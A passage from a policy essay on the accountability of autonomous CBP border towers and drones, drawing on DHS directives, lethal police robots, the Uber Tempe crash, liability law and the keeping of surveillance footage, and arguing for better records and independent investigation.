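I think it would be wrong to exclude towers from the high-impact category if agents go after people in response to their alerts. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so human review alone can't justify excluding it. The Commission reaches the opposite conclusion from DHS about much the same machine because it considers what officers do with an alert.

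### DHS's own directive

DHS Directive 139-08, issued in January 2025, bars staff from relying on AI output as the sole basis for an arrest, search, seizure or fine. A human must therefore make the decisions that burden people most, but this requirement doesn't cover launching a drone or following someone.

The word "sole" also weakens the rule, because an agent who glances at a blurred picture before stopping someone has relied on more than the label. Green found the same weakness in many such policies. A rule that requires other evidence, as Detroit's does, would be stronger.

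An earlier DHS directive, 026-11 of September 2023, went further on face recognition, requiring human examiners to review potential matches before any enforcement action. DHS later removed the directive from its website, and it is unclear whether agents still have to follow it. Even a strict internal directive gives limited protection if the department can withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

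### A law that requires autonomy

Congress has legislated on the towers, but it required them to be autonomous rather than supervised. Public Law 119-21, the budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, gave CBP about $6.2 billion for border technology. CBP may not spend that money on towers along the southwest or northern border unless it has tested and accepted them as autonomous.

The law defines an autonomous tower as one that can detect, identify, classify and track items of interest in real time without continuous human control. It doesn't define "identify", but a tower that only labels a shape as a person appears to qualify, since CBP has certified towers whose function is to detect and classify.

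The restriction does not require an operator to approve alerts, monitor the towers or check what the software discards. It sets no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. CBP, which is also the buyer, decides what counts as passing.

The law permits human oversight. A tower can detect and track people by itself even if CBP requires an operator to approve every drone launch and every decision to send officers. CBP could therefore adopt strict approval rules without losing the funding, but Congress has given it no reason to do so.

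### Stops, pursuit and the Constitution

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, limits what officers may do after an alert. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Border Patrol agents on roving patrol need specific facts that support reasonable suspicion before they stop a car to question its occupants about their immigration status. Images of someone climbing the border fence would help meet that test, but the label "person" would add very little.

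The constitutional rule concerns the grounds for a stop and doesn't require anyone to approve the robot's earlier steps. If the robot follows someone, however, courts may sometimes require a judge's warrant. In Baltimore, planes photographed much of the city during the day, which let analysts trace people's movements over time. In 2021, a federal appeals court held in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* that the police needed a warrant to use the data that way.

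That judgment would be a useful precedent for challenging drones that record everyone in a border town for weeks. It would be much less useful for challenging a 20-minute flight over open desert, where the Supreme Court has given people little constitutional protection from being watched. An agency therefore can't rely on judges to decide in advance which person a drone may follow there.

### Police robots that can kill

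When Dallas police killed Micah Johnson with a robot in July 2016, they had no special rule for doing so. Johnson had shot and killed five officers and was holding out in a college building. After negotiations failed, officers sent in the robot with about a pound of explosive. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

The general constitutional test for deadly force applied to the robot as it would have to a rifle. Under that test, the force had to be reasonable in the circumstances, including whether the suspect posed a serious threat. The test doesn't specify who must approve a robot's use or whether they must be at the scene.

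In 2022 San Francisco tried to set a rule for when police could use robots to kill. A California law passed the year before, AB 481, requires police to get their local governing body's approval for a policy on military equipment, which includes certain robots. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let police kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would be adequate. Only a few senior officers could authorise it. The police said they had no plans to fit guns to robots but might use explosives.

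After public protests, San Francisco's board reversed itself within a week. On 6 December it barred police from using robots for deadly force, which the earlier proposal would have allowed with approval, and sent the question back to a committee. The proposed approval rule was stricter than anything in force in Dallas in 2016, but many residents objected to using robots for deadly force at all, however well supervised.

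Some later rules also ban certain uses instead of requiring human oversight of them. A 2023 Illinois law that expanded police use of drones bans lethal and less-lethal weapons on them and restricts their use for face recognition. The law covers only drones, so it wouldn't stop police from putting explosives on a ground robot, as Dallas police did.

In May 2023, the Los Angeles city council accepted a donated Boston Dynamics robot dog for the police and required quarterly reports on its use. The police promised not to arm it, but this is a weaker safeguard than a legal ban because the police can revise their own policy. The reports would let the council see a change in use only after it had happened.

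State and local rules generally don't bind federal agents, so these measures don't determine what the Border Patrol may do. If CBP armed a robot, the constitutional test and the department's general rules on force would apply. The specific ban proposed in the Federation of American Scientists memo has not been adopted.

### How the Pentagon's directive compares

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It governs American military weapons and doesn't apply to police. It doesn't require a human in the loop, although people often say it does, and it doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control".

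Designers of autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use in the field. Some are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks.

The directive requires approval of a type of weapon and rules for its use, but not approval of each shot. San Francisco's abandoned policy was stricter on this point, because it would have required a senior officer to authorise each deadly use. The military allows weapons more freedom mainly for speed, since a ship may have only seconds to destroy an incoming missile. Dallas police negotiated for hours before they sent in the robot, and a police force with that much time has no comparable reason to let a machine choose when to fire.

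## Who answers for a wrongful stop, an injury or a missed rescue

Dallas police decided to kill Micah Johnson and steered the robot that killed him, so they clearly had to explain his death. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine does part of the work itself. Suppose a drone loses the man it is following, tracks a rancher instead and leads agents to him, and the rancher breaks his wrist in the struggle. The agents relied on the operator, the operator relied on the software, and the engineers who wrote the software knew nothing about the rancher.

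### Four parties who could have prevented it

People usually answer for a harm to the extent that they could have foreseen it and done something about it. The table applies this to the rancher's injury.

| Party | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | How often the drone switches to the wrong person in tests | The tracking software, its warnings and what the screen shows |
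| Agency | Whether those tests covered ranch land, and how many operators it could staff | Whether to buy the drone, where to fly it and when it may follow someone |
| Commander on duty | How many drones each operator was supervising that night | The number of flights, and what agents had to confirm before a stop |
| Operator | What the video showed | Whether to continue that one flight |

The operator had less power than anyone else involved to prevent such mistakes in general, but was the last person who could have stopped this one before the agents arrived. An investigator who works backwards from the injury will soon reach the operator, and may not look for earlier causes.

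The operator may have played no part in a missed rescue. If software labels a collapsed woman as an animal, the operator receives no alert. Engineers trained the classifier, officials accepted its alert threshold, and planners decided that nobody would check the detections it discarded. They may have made those choices years before she died, and each group can blame the others.

### The responsibility gap

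The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of machines that learn while in use. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. A manufacturer is responsible for a crash caused by badly fitted brakes, and a driver for one caused by ignoring the manual. But a machine that learns while in use can change its behaviour in ways its maker didn't foresee and its operator can't control. Matthias wrote that society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

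This argument applies only loosely to a border tower. If the tower's classifier changes only when the maker releases a new version, the maker can test each version before release. GDIT's plan to have software learn from operators whether someone is carrying a weapon would come closer to Matthias's case, especially if the software learned while in use.

Even then, unpredictable errors don't remove all responsibility. A classifier's maker can measure how often it mislabels people, even though nobody can predict which person it will mislabel next. Similarly, a drug company can't predict which patient will suffer a rare side effect, but it has to find out how common the effect is before it sells the drug. Whoever puts a tower into service with a known miss rate, or without measuring one, can answer for that choice. An agency could name that person in advance, which would also help to meet the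 tracing condition for meaningful human control.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, and the press coverage of them. Elish found that people may attribute responsibility to a human who had only limited control over an automated system, and she worries that the wrong person will be blamed.

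Her term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the definition quoted by EPIC, a network of ethnographers. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

The idea needs limits, because nearly everyone who makes a mistake at work does so within a system that somebody else designed. To separate a scapegoat from someone who was simply at fault, it helps to ask whether the person could realistically have prevented the harm, and whether others who could have prevented it escaped blame. The answer to both can be yes, as it was when a pedestrian was killed in Tempe, Arizona.

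### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was a human on the loop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video from cameras facing the road and Vasquez. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

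| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software labelled her a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The label changed to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about a second before impact |
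| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returned control to Vasquez | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Its software had detected her in plenty of time, but it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her, so it repeatedly failed to recognize that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on Vasquez to see the danger during that second, but the car didn't warn her.

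Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its safety system working, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. Uber had once put two people in each car but later removed the second. It could check recordings of its drivers but rarely did.

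The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, Arizona's lax oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Visual Expert, a website about human error, objects that this division focuses on Vasquez and overlooks the conditions that led to her inattention. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, placed more responsibility on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that hadn't put safety first, as quoted in ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

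Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at an Uber messaging program on a work phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

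Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact, so Vasquez is a poor example of a person with almost no control. But her one job was to watch a machine that seldom required intervention. People do this badly, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

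Uber could also have prevented the crash. Afterward, it put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time, made the software remember an object's movement when its label changed, and kept Volvo's safety features on. Nothing suggests that Uber couldn't have done these things earlier. Vasquez was at fault, but prosecutors charged only her, and she took the criminal blame for a death that Uber's choices had made more likely.

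Uber did face consequences outside the criminal case. Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state, and the company reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon afterwards, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. Looking only at the criminal case would therefore understate a company's accountability for its machines.

Matthias's responsibility gap is harder to see in the Tempe crash. Investigators traced the failure to particular decisions by engineers and managers, although nobody at Uber had intended or predicted Herzberg's death. They could do this because the car had recorded how its labels for Herzberg changed, and a camera had recorded where Vasquez, the driver, was looking. Without those recordings, they would have had only the death itself and Vasquez's statement to the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

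### What existing law can do

Sceptics about the responsibility gap reply that courts have long dealt with harms involving many people and complicated machines. Employers generally pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. Manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes even if they took reasonable care. Governments have accepted liability for some of the harm their officials do. Courts can apply all of these rules without deciding whether a drone can be guilty.

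The reply works quite well for the rancher with the broken wrist. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, someone hurt by a Border Patrol agent's negligence can seek compensation from the US government if they file a claim within two years. The Act also covers assault and false arrest by federal law enforcement officers. If the operator and the arresting agent were both federal employees and both acted carelessly, the rancher wouldn't have to show which of them made the decisive mistake.

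The same Act exempts decisions that involve policy judgment, even bad judgment, so it works less well against the people who designed the arrangement. Officials could argue that the exemption covers where they put a tower, how many operators they hired and how many drones they assigned to each operator. An injured person may therefore get compensation for an operator's lapse but not for the staffing decision that made the lapse likely.

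Manufacturers have a separate defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter had sued the helicopter's manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. Courts disagree about how far this defence extends beyond military equipment. If it covered border towers, a manufacturer could escape liability because CBP had approved the design, and CBP could defend itself by claiming that the approval was a policy judgment.

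US law offers much less for a missed rescue. Officials generally have no legal duty to save a stranger from a danger they didn't create. The best precedent for a family might be *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a tug's cargo was damaged after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had provided one and led sailors to rely on it, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it wasn't. A lawyer could compare the towers to that lighthouse, since officials have promoted them partly as a way to help people in distress. But reliance would be harder to show, because most people who cross the desert unlawfully try to stay out of the towers' sight.

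European product law now fits these cases better than it did. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a company won't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a person whom officers wrongly stopped and released unhurt would need to rely on another law.

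Sinclair proposes strict liability for lethal-force errors by autonomous police machines. The victim's family would have to show that the machine killed someone in error, but not that anyone had been careless. The responsibility gap would then no longer prevent compensation, and the police would have a reason to buy safer machines. Extending the rule to other injuries that a robot causes directly would be sensible. The rule couldn't easily cover missed rescues, because someone would still have to prove that the tower should have detected the person and that help would have come in time.

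The law usually makes some organisation liable for a physical injury, but proving the claim is harder. The rancher can't show that the drone switched targets unless somebody kept the video, and a dead woman's family may not know that a tower was near her.

### What a useful record contains

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Every robot would continuously record its sensor data and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. The recorder would achieve little without independent investigators. Winfield and Jirotka point out that flying is safe partly because such investigators examine crashes and publish what they find.

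A recorder for enforcement robots would need to log the operator's actions as well as the robot's. Suppose the rancher's file shows that the drone lost its target at 02:14:07 and began tracking another person at 02:14:31. The screen still displayed the first man's label, with a score of 0.91 and the recommendation "continue". The operator opened the request at 02:16:10 and approved it two seconds later. An investigator can see from this that the software didn't flag the switch, the screen was misleading and the operator can hardly have looked. If the file held only the approval, the whole mistake would appear to be the operator's.

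The file should also show how many other alerts were waiting, how long the operator had been on shift, which software version and threshold were in use, and when the radio link dropped. Those details are evidence about the commander, the agency and the maker. Without them, the file would document the operator more fully than anyone else, even though the operator had the least power.

The operator's account is also useful if they give it before watching the recording. The Project On Government Oversight (2022) asked US Customs and Border Protection to bar officials from watching body-camera footage before they write their first report, and to preserve that report. The same rule would suit drone operators, because someone who has watched the replay may sincerely remember noticing things they missed at the time.

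Recorders also fail, and sometimes nobody notices. The DHS inspector general asked staff at 49 land border crossings about their security cameras. According to HSToday, 33 provided reports showing recording gaps of less than a day to about four and a half months. Staff at 21 of the 49 hadn't known of a problem until they looked for footage. Somebody had to check the system by hand for a red "X" to learn that a camera had stopped recording. A robot should alert its operator when its recorder stops, and the agency should take the robot out of service if nobody fixes the fault.

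### How long to keep it

A missed rescue may come to light only when a hiker finds bones many months later. Investigators would then need the robot's raw video and radar data, because a log of alerts won't help much in working out whether someone walked past without setting one off. This data would have to be kept much longer than the data on an aircraft's recorder, which can be overwritten after about a day of flying because a plane crash is obvious right away.

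Keeping video for two years would match the time limit for a claim against the federal government. It would also cover most discoveries of remains and leave some time to investigate. One video stream of five megabits a second fills about 20 terabytes a year, so two years of video from 803 towers would need roughly 32,000 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 a terabyte a month, storage would cost less than $8 million a year, compared with the $1.297 billion that CBP has set aside for towers. Using several cameras on each tower would multiply the storage cost, and moving so much data from remote hilltops could cost more than storing it.

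Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because two years of video from a tower above San Clemente would show who visited whom. Under its own principles, DHS should keep personal information only as long as necessary. CBP could reduce the risk by ending its staff's access after 30 days and giving an outside body sole access from then on. That body would open a recording only for a death, an injury or a complaint, and only for the relevant place and hours. Residents would still have to trust that nobody would widen the access later, so a law should set the limits.

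### An outside investigator and a remedy

CBP and the towers' makers both have an interest in finding that the towers worked. An investigator who answers to neither should be able to question staff and engineers, order both organizations to preserve data, and publish the findings. The NTSB is a good model, but it doesn't assign fault, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This encourages people to speak frankly, but an injured person then needs another way to seek compensation and needs access to the underlying recordings.

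The remedy should fit the harm. If a drone wrongly follows someone, that person may want an explanation and the deletion of the video. If agents wrongly detain someone, that person should also be able to have the record corrected and claim compensation. A family whose relative died may mainly want to know whether a tower detected their relative. POGO proposed that CBP release body-camera footage to the people in it through a process separate from freedom-of-information requests, and CBP could release tower and drone video the same way.

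However, people can't complain about a wrong they don't know about. The rancher met the agents, but someone a drone followed for an hour and then left alone may never find out. An outside auditor could review a random sample of flights and notify people officers had no good reason to follow, if it could identify them without intruding further.

### The American towers

CBP has some of what this list requires, since operators can replay the events that its autonomous towers store. It is also supposed to record when it installed each tower and when the tower was working, according to Uno TV.

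The retention period for tower footage is far too short. Uno TV, drawing on MIT Technology Review's investigation, reports that footage from Anduril's towers is kept for only 30 days unless an investigation is open. If a hiker finds someone's remains after six months, the footage will have been gone for about five months. Even when searchers find a body the same day, as they did with José Morales Bernal, someone has to open an investigation within 30 days to preserve the footage. Yet CBP's policy is to keep the records it uses to train the towers' software, so it can evidently store images for longer.

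*Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's recommendations, states that CBP has no requirement or process for investigating a death as a possible surveillance failure. The magazine's sources said the agency had been able to audit deaths near towers since at least 2015 and had never done so. An audit would be useful even without the deleted video, because CBP could compare each death with the hours the tower was working and its stored events. This could at least separate the deaths near broken towers from those near working ones.

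According to VirasoroVirtual, when reporters asked about particular deaths, an Anduril spokeswoman referred them to CBP, which didn't answer. Anduril doesn't operate the towers, but it trained the classifier and is best placed to explain why the system would mistake a group of people for cattle. A contract could require the maker to help investigate every death within a tower's range.

MIT Technology Review recommends that CBP audit the deaths, fix its tracking of deaths and remains, record when a tower leads to an arrest, and check each new death against its tower database. These steps would fill much of the gap in evidence. The tracking does need fixing, since GAO found that many cases never reached the agency's own database. But all four steps leave CBP to investigate itself. GAO and the inspector general audit programmes from outside, but neither has a duty to tell a family what happened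 to their relative.

The agency's rules for its staff are also thin. In December 2024 GAO reported that CBP's policies for technologies it uses in public didn't always address key privacy protections. The policies for the towers, tethered surveillance balloons and ground sensors addressed none of the six protections GAO checked, as EFF points out. These include limits on how long to keep personal information and audits of how staff use it. CBP replied that its published privacy assessments covered these protections to some extent. GAO rejected this because those assessments inform the public and don't adequately instruct the people who run the equipment. CBP accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the policies and expected to finish by November 2025. GAO lists the recommendation as open and has not confirmed what CBP did.

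These findings mean that an operator who misused the video or deleted something important might not have broken any written rule for the towers. It would then be hard to hold the operator responsible, and unfair to blame them alone. The findings don't prove that anyone misused the video.

DHS has meanwhile weakened the offices that might press CBP to improve. In June 2025, DHS asked GAO to drop two recommendations about checking surveillance technology for bias, because it had sent layoff notices to staff in its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. GAO refused and pointed out that the law establishes the position of the officer who heads that office. Spencer Reynolds, a former DHS lawyer, told The Intercept that the department's oversight of technology was weak "in the best of times" and that its private contractors don't answer to the public.

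In October 2025 DHS also decided to dissolve the office that oversaw its largest purchases. GAO reports that three months later officials didn't know how much oversight the department would continue to provide, and that by May 2026 they had re-established at least one part of the office. The office oversaw programmes and didn't investigate deaths. But it costs less to require better records during a purchase, when CBP can refuse to accept a tower that doesn't keep them, than to change the towers after delivery.

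Marketplace reports that a member of Congress has proposed ending the tower programme. Ending it would prevent future failures by the towers, along with any rescues they make possible, but it wouldn't help the families of people who have already died learn what the cameras recorded. Congress could order CBP now to stop deleting footage from places where people are missing, whether or not it ends the programme.
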